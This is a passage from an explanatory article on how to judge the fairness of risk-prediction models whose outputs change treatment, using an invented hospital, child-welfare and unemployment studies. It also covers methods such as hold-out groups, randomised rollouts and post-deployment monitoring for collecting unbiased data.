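| Survival if treated | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Treatment benefit | 40 points | 40 points | 0 points |

Most of the literature on fixed-treatment measures uses the outcome without treatment. That suits the problems this literature addresses, where a high risk should lead to help, such as finding the children most at risk if nobody investigates a report of abuse. It fails here because survival without treatment is 20 percent in every column, so a measure that uses it would have the same value in both worlds.

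Comparing the predictions with survival under treatment does distinguish the two cases. The retrained model predicts 20 percent survival for group B. If 60 percent would survive with treatment, that prediction is 40 points too low, while the prediction for group A is exactly right. If treatment never helps group B, both predictions are right. A doctor needs this comparison before taking a low score to mean that treatment would be futile.

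Treatment benefit is the better target, though, because futility is a judgement about what treatment adds. Suppose 30 percent of one kind of patient survive with treatment and none survive without it, while 90 percent of another kind survive with treatment and 85 percent without it. Doctors following a rule that required a 40 percent chance of survival with treatment would judge treatment futile for the first kind and treat the second, although treating 100 patients would save 30 lives in the first case and five in the second. Survival with treatment is an adequate substitute only where nearly everyone dies without treatment, as with infants born at 22 weeks.

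Measuring benefit also has a drawback. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, note that a fairness measure of this kind cannot use both of a person's potential outcomes, because nobody ever observes both. An examiner therefore cannot calculate a model's miss rate among patients whom treatment would have saved. If survival in group B is 20 percent without treatment and 60 percent with it, treatment might save 40 in every 100 patients and harm nobody, or save 60 and kill 20. The average benefit is 40 percentage points either way. Examiners can compare average benefit between groups, and between kinds of patient within a group, but they cannot tell which individuals would benefit.

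### How equalising recorded error rates can add to the harm

Coston and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a school that wants to predict which pupils will fail an exam. Tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every pupil who has a tutor passes. Suppose that 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and a perfect model flags exactly those 80 pupils. Twenty of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass. In the records, 80 boys passed and the model had flagged 20 of them, a false positive rate of 25 percent. Sixty girls passed and the model had flagged none of them, so their rate is zero. An auditor who trusted these figures would conclude that the model is unfair to boys, even though only boys got help.

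Trying to correct such a gap can hurt people. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with equal risk. Treatment prevented 90 percent of bad outcomes in both groups, but 71 percent of one group received it and only 40 percent of the other. Their model estimated risk without treatment equally well for both. They then applied a standard correction that equalises error rates on recorded outcomes. Because the model scores people rather than making yes-or-no predictions, the false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the predicted risk among people who have the bad outcome.

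| False negative rate | Group treated more | Group treated less |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Recorded outcomes, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes if untreated, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes if untreated, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The riskiest people were the most likely to get treatment, so in the group treated more, those who still had a bad outcome tended to have lower scores. This slightly raised that group's recorded false negative rate. To remove the difference, the correction lowered the other group's scores by more. If a high score brings treatment, the group that already got less treatment would get even less.

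Coston and colleagues proved that equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates on untreated outcomes (those people would have had without treatment) only if a particular balance holds between the groups' treatment rates and outcomes. The natural way to meet this condition requires, among other things, that people with the same prediction and the same untreated outcome are equally likely to be treated in either group. An examiner who knew this was true would have little reason to worry about past treatment. Otherwise, the condition holds only if several unrelated quantities happen to cancel out.

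Coston and colleagues also studied more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. They built one model from all the recorded outcomes and another to predict the chance of a further report within six months if nobody investigated. The second model seemed poorly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because staff investigated reports about Black children more often and an investigation lowers the risk of another report. It was well calibrated for both races when judged by estimated outcomes without an investigation.

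Those estimates assume that the files contain everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome, an assumption nobody can test. The researchers therefore compared the models with what social workers later did. At the existing rate of investigation, the model trained on recorded outcomes would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers eventually placed the child outside the home, compared with 27 percent for the other model. This is somewhat reassuring, though social workers' decisions can be biased too.

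### Correcting an existing score

Mishler and colleagues use another school to show that a model with equal recorded error rates across groups can leave one group worse off than no model would. Without a tutor, 40 percent of minority pupils and 20 percent of majority pupils would fail. Before adopting the model, the school gives tutors to 60 percent of the minority pupils who need one and 40 percent of the majority pupils who do. On recorded results, the model has a false positive rate of 10 percent and a true positive rate of 80 percent in both groups.

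Suppose 80 percent of pupils who would fail without a tutor pass with one. Of the minority pupils who need a tutor, 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8) then appear in the records as passes, and the model flags 10 percent of them. The other 52 percent appear as failures, and the model flags 80 percent of those. In total, it flags 46 percent of the minority pupils in need. The same calculation gives 58 percent for majority pupils. If the school now assigns tutors only to flagged pupils, the share of minority pupils in need who get a tutor falls from 60 to 46 percent, while the majority's share rises from 40 to 58 percent. More effective tutoring would make the minority's share fall further, because more of the pupils who need a tutor would appear in the records as passes.

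Their remedy adjusts an existing model's output so that error rates on untreated outcomes are about equal across groups. It adapts the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for recorded outcomes. The developer first estimates these error rates in each group, then chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and prediction, that determine how often to flip a prediction at random. A standard optimisation finds the probabilities that cause the fewest errors while keeping the gaps between groups below a chosen limit. The corrected model then needs only the person's group and the original prediction.

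Mishler and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, using data on 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They counted defendants who left jail within three days of arrest as untreated.

| Error rate if released | Black defendants, before | White defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
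| False negatives | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The overall error rate rose from 36 to 39 percent. The gap in false positives narrowed mostly because white defendants fared worse, since the method changed 23 percent of their low-risk scores to high and only 9 percent of Black defendants' high-risk scores to low. Mishler and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method and draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS. But it shows that error rates can be equalized without making anyone in the disadvantaged group much better off. If a hospital used the method, the random flips could also give two patients with identical records and scores different recommendations.

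In extreme cases the correction becomes useless. When Mishler and colleagues applied it to the hotline data and counted a missed case as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the corrected model flagged every family, which satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

Hospitals can calculate fixed-treatment measures for models already in use. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, examined a COVID-19 model that a health system in the American Midwest had used to decide whom to transfer to specialised hospitals. They divided 3,519 patients into six groups by age and race, and estimated the model's error rates for each group if no one had been transferred. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age group. There was barely enough data for six groups, and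 too few cases among younger Black patients to calculate a margin of error for their false negative rate.

### Changing the treatment is different from changing the group

Wastvedt and colleagues call their approach "counterfactual fairness", but the phrase more often means that a model's prediction for a person would stay the same if they belonged to a different group. This means changing their race or sex, for example, along with everything in their record that follows from it.

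Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, applied a version of this to predictions of death in hospital and long hospital stays. It requires a patient's prediction to be the same in either group only when the patient's outcome would also be the same. Checking this requires a model of how group membership affects the rest of the patient's record. The researchers trained a neural network as a substitute for such a model, and they acknowledge that observational data alone generally cannot establish whether a predictor meets the condition.

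Coston and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that removing the effects of past discrimination from a risk estimate can hide the need for help that the discrimination created. Suppose a girl is likely to fail because her parents and earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If she had been a boy all along, she might not need a tutor, so a school that used the risk she would have had as a boy could deny her one.

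A model that predicted 42 percent survival for everyone in the invented hospital would pass the test of changing the group, but it would still understate every patient's chance of survival with treatment. In the scenario where treatment never helps group B, a correct estimate of treatment benefit might fail the test because the benefit differs between the groups.

### Forecasting who will end up better off

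All the measures so far judge predictions. Zezulka and Genin argue that an examiner should instead forecast how a policy will change the distribution of the good that matters, such as survival or a job, and compare that with the situation before deployment. They call this prospective fairness. Their theorem gives the outcome rate in each group after deployment as a sum over every kind of person and every available treatment of

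past outcome rate for that kind of person with that treatment × share of that kind in the group × share of that kind who will get that treatment under the new rule

The first two factors come from past records, and the third comes from the proposed rule. The earlier forecast for the invented hospital is a simple case of this calculation. Group B's forecast survival rate is (20 percent × 1 × 1) for no treatment plus (60 percent × 1 × 0) for treatment, which equals 20 percent.

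The theorem assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, that each treatment keeps working as well as before, and that the mix of people stays the same. It also requires that the new rule give people only treatments that similar people have received before. After a year in which nobody in group B got treatment, the latest records contain no outcome rate for treated members of that group, so the formula cannot be used to forecast what treating them would achieve.

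Zezulka and Genin tested the approach on Swiss records of people who lost their jobs in 2003, using half of a sample of 64,296 people for their simulations. In the data, 43.6 percent of women and 39.7 percent of men stayed unemployed for a year. The simulated employment service gave training places first to the people with the highest predicted risk, as the Flemish service in Belgium does when deciding whom to contact. It chose the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each person. Zezulka and Genin compared ordinary risk scores with scores adjusted towards equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates for women and men.

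| | Women still unemployed | Men still unemployed | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal-opportunity scores | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary scores, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal-opportunity scores, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The adjustment widened the gap because it lowered women's scores towards men's, which moved women down the queue. Scores adjusted for demographic parity also left a larger gap than ordinary scores. Zezulka and Genin conclude that someone should forecast how fairness constraints will affect outcomes before imposing them, not that such constraints always make outcomes worse.

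They also simulated a rule like the one the Austrian employment service planned, which gives priority to people with medium risk. Adjusted scores again left a larger gender gap than ordinary ones. With ordinary scores, this rule left 38.6 percent of people unemployed, the same share as the Flemish-style rule, and a slightly wider gender gap. Under either rule, sending people to the programme with the highest estimated benefit instead of a random one cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points. The simulations assume that a programme helps its participants without taking jobs from others, which would be less plausible after a fivefold expansion.

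A forecast for the first deployment can be too optimistic about later ones. In the hypothetical hospital, for example, the survival gap could keep widening for years as the hospital retrained its model. Examiners who expect retraining should extend the forecast to cover several rounds of it.

Evaluators also need to look at the outcomes themselves alongside the gap. The invented hospital could close its survival gap by treating nobody. Survival would then be 20 percent in both groups, and 440 more people would die each year than before it adopted the model.

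### Why unequal accuracy need not mean an unfair model

Many audits calculate accuracy separately for each group and treat any difference as a fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is unreliable even when the data represent the population well. The best possible model will usually perform differently in groups with different mixes of patients. For example, the paper proves that a model can be as accurate as the data allow in every group and still have unequal true and false positive rates.

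The calibrated mortality model in the earlier example missed 20 percent of deaths in the older group and 43 percent in the younger group, which had a smaller share of high-risk patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the groups so that they have the same mix of high-risk and low-risk patients. If each high-risk younger patient gets a weight of 2 and each low-risk one a weight of two thirds, the model misses 20 percent of deaths in both groups. The difference in miss rates therefore came from the mix of risk, but the younger patients whose deaths the model missed still went without help.

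Reweighting would not remove the gap in the invented hospital, where both groups have the same illness. A gap that remains after reweighting means people with similar records have different outcomes, and the examiner still has to find out whether care or illness is responsible. Adjusting for too much is also a danger. If poor access to doctors means group B's patients reach hospital with later-stage cancer, matching the groups on stage would remove the effect of poor access from the comparison.

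Pfohl and colleagues advise stating such causal assumptions openly. They add that when the data leave out certain people, separate accuracy figures for each group and reweighting may not be valid unless it is known why those people are missing. Their main analysis also assumes that accurate prediction from past data is the right goal, which is in doubt for a hospital that may have undertreated a group for years.

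### Whether changing behaviour removes the conflict between measures

Examiners often have to choose between measures because a model cannot satisfy all of them. In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that if the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values, except in special cases. The reason lies in the formula

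positive predictive value = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

where π is the share of the group with the outcome, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. With a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups, a positive prediction is right 86 percent of the time if π is 60 percent, but only 50 percent of the time if π is 20 percent. Mishler and colleagues note that fixing the treatment does not remove this conflict, because potential outcomes can also be more common in one group.

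But π may change in response to the model. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024), Somerstep, Ritov and Sun argue that a policy can steer the population until the groups have equal outcome rates, which removes the conflict. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Penn and Patty agree that equal rates would remove the conflict, but object that some inequalities persist under any policy. They ask what it would take to equalise the rates anyway.

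In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as paying taxes honestly, and then faces a classifier that sees only a noisy signal of what they did. A person complies if

cost of complying ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

where the stakes are the value of a favourable decision compared with an unfavourable one. Penn and Patty first equalise the error rates by randomly altering some decisions. They then adjust the stakes separately for each group until equal shares comply. They prove that some combination of classifier and stakes always achieves equal error rates and equal predictive values without discouraging compliance.

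The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Suppose the burden of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other, and that TPR − FPR is 0.6. Half of the first group comply even if the stakes (the value of a favourable decision to them) are zero. For half of the second group to comply, their stakes must be 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Penn and Patty prove that whenever complying is more burdensome throughout one group in this way, equal stakes cannot reconcile the two measures. Equal stakes can work if the two burden distributions cross, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance.

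The disagreement is therefore more about what must be given up to remove the conflict, and whether groups will converge without permanently unequal treatment, than about whether the conflict can disappear. Neither answer applies directly to survival predictions. Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and other characteristics that people cannot change in response to a classifier, and patients cannot choose to survive in response to a reward.

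A hospital can also change π without attaching different consequences to the same decision. If treatment helps group B, treating everyone in the invented hospital brings survival to 60 percent in both groups, and the measures no longer conflict. If treatment never helps group B, its survival stays at 20 percent, compared with 60 percent in the other group, and the conflict remains. Here too, the hospital needs an estimate of treatment benefit to know whether it can remove the conflict.

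### Matching the measure to the question

If a hospital withholds treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, the most informative figures are how much each group benefits from treatment and each group's forecast survival under the new rule. The other measures are useful for narrower purposes.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Groups getting positive predictions at different rates | Whether the difference reflects need, illness or past care | Predictions and group |
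| Calibration within groups, on recorded outcomes | Predictions that are too high or too low for a group under current care | Harm that current care causes; it is perfect in the retrained invented hospital | Predictions, group and recorded outcomes |
| Equalized odds, on recorded outcomes | Unequal error rates under current care | Whether care or illness explains the gap; people whom treatment rescued count as false alarms | Predictions, group and recorded outcomes |
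| Fixed-treatment measures, outcome if untreated | Failure to find people who need help | False futility, when the groups do equally badly without treatment | The above, plus who got treatment and why, with untreated people of every kind |
| Fixed-treatment measures, outcome if treated | Predictions that understate what treatment can achieve | Patients who would do just as well without treatment | The above, but with treated people of every kind |
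| Treatment benefit by group | False futility | Which individuals benefit, and harms hidden within an average | Treated and untreated people of every kind, or a randomised trial |
| Changing a person's group | Predictions that depend on group membership | Errors about treatment that affect both groups equally, and needs that discrimination created | A full causal model of how group membership affects the record |
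| Forecast outcomes after deployment | A rule that will widen the gap | Later effects of retraining, unless the forecast covers several rounds | Past outcomes by treatment and kind of person, and the exact new rule |

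## Collecting the data that the measure needs

To find out whether treatment is futile for group B, an examiner has to know how its members fare when doctors treat them. The invented hospital's newest records contain no such patients, because under the 40 percent rule nobody in group B gets treatment. But before the hospital adopted the model, its doctors treated 300 patients in group B, and 180 of them survived. That is a survival rate of 60 percent, plus or minus about 5.5 points. If the hospital kept those records and they note who received treatment, it may already have the data to show the mistake.

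### When to trust the old 60 percent

The 300 treated patients have to stand in for all 1,000. Coston and colleagues set out three conditions for this kind of inference about outcomes without treatment, and the same conditions work for outcomes with treatment.

*Consistency* means that a treated patient's record shows the outcome of the treatment in question, and that treating one patient does not affect another. It would fail if the hospital had since changed the drug, or if treating 700 more people would overload the nurses and make everyone's care worse.

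*Exchangeability* means that among patients whose records look alike, the choice of whom to treat was unrelated to how they would have fared. This holds in the invented hospital by assumption. On a real ward, a doctor may have chosen not to treat a patient because they looked frail, but not recorded the frailty, and no test on the records can rule this out.

*Positivity*, or overlap, means that patients of every kind had some chance of getting the treatment. The feedback loop violates this condition for group B. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that overlap is more likely to fail when the algorithm is more accurate.

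Old records also become outdated as treatments and patients change, so the hospital eventually needs new data. The ways to collect it appear below, from strongest to weakest.

### Randomising which hospitals get the model

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which wards, hospitals or teams use the model. Suppose ten hospitals like the invented one use it and ten do not. If 20 percent of group B patients survive in the hospitals with the model and 32 percent survive in those without it, the model causes 12 more deaths per 100 group B patients.

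The same trial also provides an estimate of the treatment benefit. The model lowered group B's treatment rate by 30 percentage points and its survival rate by 12, so the estimated benefit of treatment is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4, or a 40-point increase in survival. This instrumental-variable estimate applies to the patients who lost treatment because of the model, and it assumes that the model affects survival only by changing who gets treated.

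The division fails if the model changes nobody's care. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that randomised which caseworkers could see a tool recommending programmes for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

Hospitals that object to going without the model may accept a stepped rollout, in which every site eventually gets it, in an order set by lottery. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial in Wales that used this approach to give general practices a score for emergency admissions.

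### Holding some patients out

A hold-out group consists of people whose care the model deliberately does not guide. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large this group should be. Their example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a model refitted on those women would underestimate their risk. Nobody calculates a score for women in the hold-out group, their doctors follow ordinary practice, and the developer retrains the model on data from that group alone.

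Its size is a trade-off:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

N is the total number of people and n is the number held out. The average cost per person is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n people. Holding out more women improves the score for everyone else but leaves more women without it.

For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the group size that minimized the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was about 10,300, or 2.6 percent. A method with looser assumptions about k₂ gave about 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 against 8,172). Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the ASPRE data, so they used simulated data to estimate how accuracy improves with n. They recommend choosing a group that is too large over one that is too small, because the expected number of cases can rise quickly when the group is too small but rises slowly when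 it is too large.

Under the usual assumptions, the best size for the held-out group grows with the square root of the population. This is awkward for small hospitals because they would have to hold out a larger share of their patients. Scaled down to a hospital with 4,000 patients, the rule would mean holding out roughly 1,000, or a quarter.

A hold-out group shows what happens under usual care, so it carries over the original bias in that care. Suppose the invented hospital holds out a tenth of its patients, including 100 from group B. Doctors treat 30 of the 100, and 18 of those survive. Of the 70 they leave untreated, 14 survive. A model retrained on survival alone again predicts 32 percent for group B, and the rule again denies treatment to everyone in group B outside the hold-out group. The hold-out group keeps the prediction from falling to 20 percent, but it doesn't correct the first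 mistake.

The hold-out group does preserve overlap. Each year it supplies 30 treated patients from group B, so a developer who uses the treatment column can keep checking the 60 percent figure. It also shows the harm directly, since 32 percent of held-out patients in group B survive, compared with 20 percent of the rest of the group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against the shortcut of using patients who received a score but no treatment, since those patients are not a random sample.

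### Randomising near the threshold

A hospital can also limit the lottery to patients near the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 40 percent predicted survival, the hospital might treat a random half of the patients between 30 and 50 percent. In the invented hospital, that band contains all of group B and none of group A, so the lottery would test treatment only in group B. A band from 35 to 45 percent would contain nobody. Real models' predictions are more spread out, but the result still applies only to patients inside the band, and a patient with a 10 percent prediction may respond differently.

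*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a wider version. A local mental health service randomly made some people eligible for additional outreach and gave the others only its existing services. Among those eligible, it chose people from every tier of predicted risk instead of just the top. The results could therefore be used to test the predictions and to measure how much people at each level of risk gain from help.

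Without a lottery, an examiner can compare patients just above a threshold with patients just below it, assuming that the two groups differ little except in treatment. This is called regression discontinuity, and *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) draws on it.

### Using disagreements that already exist

Doctors and hospitals differ in whom they treat, and these differences are free to use. Suppose a second hospital treats 70 percent of its group B patients and 48 percent survive. Its treatment rate is 40 points higher than the invented hospital's old rate, and its survival rate is 16 points higher. Dividing 16 by 0.40 again gives a benefit of 40 points.

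This assumes that the two hospitals have similar patients and are equally good at everything else. Rysavy and colleagues could partly check the second assumption with infants born at 25 and 26 weeks, because hospitals hardly differ in which of those infants they treat.

Feng and colleagues also mention encouragement designs. A hospital might remind a random half of its doctors to consider treatment for patients like those in group B, but leave every decision to the doctors. The calculation is the same as for the cluster trial.

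### Correcting old records

If doctors chose which patients to treat by severity, and the records include severity, weighting can correct for that selection. In the earlier version of the invented hospital with mild and severe cases, doctors treated all 500 mildly ill patients in group A and 300 of the 500 severely ill. Survival among the treated was 65 percent, which was too high because mild cases were over-represented. Weighting counts each treated patient as 1 divided by the chance that a patient of that severity was treated. The 400 mild survivors count once each because every mild patient was treated. Severe patients had a 60 percent chance of treatment, so the 120 severe survivors count as 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200. The weighted total is 600 survivors out of 1,000 patients, which gives the correct rate of 60 percent.

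The calculation breaks down for group B, because doctors treated none of its severely ill patients and the formula would divide by zero.

Coston and colleagues prefer doubly robust estimation, which combines weighting with a model of the outcome. For survival with treatment, it is the average over all patients of

m + (T ÷ π) × (Y − m)

where m is the model's predicted survival with treatment, π is the estimated chance of treatment, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and Y is 1 for a survivor. Suppose m is badly wrong for group A, at 70 percent for mild cases and 30 percent for severe ones, an average of 50. Among the treated, 50 more mild patients survived than predicted, and 30 more severe ones, who count as 50 after weighting. Those 100 extra survivors add 10 points and bring the estimate to 60. If instead m is right and π is wrong, the errors Y − m cancel out and the answer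 is still 60. It goes wrong when both are wrong, or when doctors acted on something nobody recorded.

The choice of evaluation method can change which model looks better. On the child-welfare hotline data, the model trained on recorded outcomes scored better under the usual evaluation, but the model that predicts risk if nobody investigates scored better under doubly robust evaluation. The two looked equally good when checked only on families that nobody investigated. The doubly robust result is consistent with the earlier comparison with social workers' decisions to place children outside the home. The model of risk if nobody investigates predicted those decisions with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the model trained on recorded outcomes.

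A cruder correction is to fit the model only to people who had full treatment. According to *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*, the developers of the max-ICH score for bleeding in the brain did this by excluding patients whose doctors limited care early. The score may predict outcomes that are too good, as a model trained without the uncertain deaths in Pittsburgh would.

### Bounds when something may be missing

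An examiner who doubts exchangeability can calculate how far off the 60 percent could be. Nobody knows how the 700 untreated patients in group B would have fared with treatment. If all of them would have died, survival with treatment would be 180 in 1,000, or 18 percent. If all of them would have lived, it would be 88 percent. That range is too wide to support a conclusion, and after a year under the model's rule it would widen to 0 to 100 percent.

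The examiner can more usefully work out how large the hidden difference would need to be. Of the 700 untreated patients, 20 percent survived, so treating them would have been futile on average only if their survival rate with treatment had also been 20 percent, a third of the rate among the 300 treated patients. The whole group's survival rate with treatment would fall below the 40 percent line only if the rate for the 700 were under about 31 percent. The examiner can show the doctors these figures and ask whether the patients they passed over were really that much sicker.

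| Method | Cost | Who bears the risk | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomised rollout | High; it can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end | Patients wherever the lottery assigns the worse option | Treatment rates barely differ between the arms |
| Hold-out group | Moderate, and it recurs with every update | Held-out patients if the score helps, everyone else if it harms | Treatment in the hold-out group drifts towards treatment elsewhere, as doctors learn the model's habits |
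| Lottery near the threshold | Moderate; staff must run it on the ward | Patients in the band who draw the worse option | Doctors override the draw, or scores bunch just above the threshold |
| Differences between doctors or hospitals | Low, but it needs data from several sites | Nobody beyond existing care | Survival also differs among patients whom every site treats |
| Weighting or doubly robust estimation | Low, if records include treatment and severity | Future patients, if the answer is wrong | A few patients dominate; a 2 percent chance of treatment means counting someone 50 times |
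| Bounds | Low | Future patients, if the assumed limits are wrong | The range includes both futility and a large benefit |

### How many patients it takes

For a trial with two equal arms, a standard approximation is

patients per arm = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the survival rates in the two arms. The 7.85 gives 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent two-sided test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference.

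If 20 percent of patients survive in one arm and 60 percent in the other, this gives about 20 patients per arm. If the rates are 20 and 30 percent, the benefit is a quarter of the size and this gives about 290 patients per arm, nearly 15 times as many.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a smaller required sample size for a related test, in which researchers assign predictions at random and see whether outcomes differ. Their formula gives about 12 and 144 people per arm for the same rates, but it has no term for power, so a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per arm were too few to detect differences close to zero. On a ward, random predictions would also mean giving doctors made-up prognoses, which researchers can avoid by randomising whether doctors see the real score.

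Required sample sizes are hardest to reach for small groups. Suppose group C makes up 2 percent of a hospital's 2,000 patients a year, or 40 people. A trial with 20 patients per arm takes one year and can detect a benefit of 40 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point benefit takes 580 patients, or more than 14 years of admissions. If the true benefit were 10 points, the one-year trial would find a significant result only about one time in ten. Someone could then easily conclude that treatment is futile for group C when it would save one patient in ten. Fifteen similar hospitals could together recruit the 580 patients in a year.

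Most designs need more than these minimums:

- Testing whether two groups benefit differently takes about four times as many patients in total as testing for a benefit of the same size in one group.
- Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so cluster trials need extra. With 51 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the number doubles.
- A reminder that raises group B's treatment rate from 30 to 40 percent would raise survival only from 32 to 36 percent, and detecting that takes about 2,200 patients per arm.

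The old records of group B, with 300 treated and 700 untreated patients, are easily large enough to detect a 40-point benefit. Their weakness is possible selection bias, which a larger sample would not correct.

### Watching the model after release

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

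A useful log records each patient's group, the prediction and model version, the treatment offered and given, any override and its reason, and the outcome. It should include patients who never got a score. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends measuring how closely doctors follow the model, so that nobody mistakes successful prevention for a faulty model. When doctors treat patients despite a poor prediction, they also restore a little overlap, although they probably pick the patients who look strongest.

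Treatment rates give the earliest warning. The invented hospital admits about 19 patients from group B each week. If doctors were still treating 30 percent of them, the chance of a week with no treatments would be about 1 in 900, so one such week under the new rule is enough to signal a change. Detecting the fall in survival from 32 to 20 percent takes about 110 patients, or six weeks of admissions, plus the time the outcome takes to appear. The AUC rises under the new rule, so it gives no warning of either change.

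Monitoring accuracy properly is harder, because treatment changes the outcomes needed to measure it. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) consider models that predict the risk patients would face without extra treatment, and ask whether it is enough to monitor only untreated patients. This isn't enough for the AUC or the overall error rate, because untreated patients mostly have low scores. It can be enough for calibration if patients with the same score are equally likely to be treated whatever their true risk.

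It can also work if doctors select patients for treatment in the same way throughout. Suppose doctors treat the patients who look sickest among those with a predicted risk of 30 percent, so that only 25 percent of the untreated have the event. If that figure later rises to 35 percent, the 10-point rise is real because the same selection affects both figures, though neither shows what the whole group's risk would be without treatment. But doctors' trust in a model tends to change in its first months of use, and their selection may change with it. The data for monitoring also have to stay separate from the data for retraining.

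Feng and colleagues (2023) compared ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where the treatment is an early follow-up appointment. They simulated a sudden loss of accuracy after 500 patients. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to react and sometimes among the slowest. Of the monitors that allowed for treatment, the most powerful checked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup, adding up the excess errors until the total crossed a limit. Monitors based on average predictive values, or on predictive values for each subgroup, took longer to react.

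A monitor cannot check predictions about a treatment that nobody gets. Randomising the appointments sped up detection only when the change affected the treatment that doctors gave less often, which is the situation facing a hospital worried about group B.

Fybish and Susnjak describe a newer tool, CB-PDD, designed to determine whether the model or something else caused a change in the data. Even when the cause is known, someone still has to decide whether the change is good for patients.

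### Whether it is ethical to randomise

Doctors owe each patient the best care they can give, and randomly assigning patients to a hold-out group seems to break that duty. Researchers usually justify randomisation in medical trials by equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that this defence often fails for a hold-out group, because experts are no longer uncertain once a score has been shown to work, and nobody should be using a score that has been shown not to. Equipoise might exist only when the score is first deployed, which is a reason to randomise then.

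The usual reply is that using an untested rule is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. The 40 percent rule takes treatment away from 300 people a year in group B, none of whom agreed to it. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would never learn of the 120 extra deaths. A randomised rollout would expose fewer people to the same rule and probably catch the harm.

This reply is persuasive against adopting the rule untested, but it does not justify every trial. If the examiner trusts the 60 percent in the old records, there is no uncertainty left, so randomly refusing treatment to group B would be wrong and the hospital should treat them. A lottery is easier to defend when the records leave the answer uncertain or when treatment is scarce. If the invented hospital can treat only 1,100 of its 2,000 patients, a lottery treats 55 percent of each group, 42 percent of each group survive,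 and total deaths stay at 1,160, as under the old policy. It also yields 550 treated and 450 untreated patients in each group, chosen without regard to prognosis. But if some patients benefit more than others, more people die under a lottery than under a well-informed rule.

Whether a hold-out group is acceptable also depends on how much harm a missing score can do. Chislett and colleagues think one could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission over the next year, because general practitioners have time and other information to act on. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which rescores hospital patients every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could kill. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out group, because everyone then gets worse predictions after the model is updated. They accept that this argument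 fails where leaving even one person without a score is intolerable.

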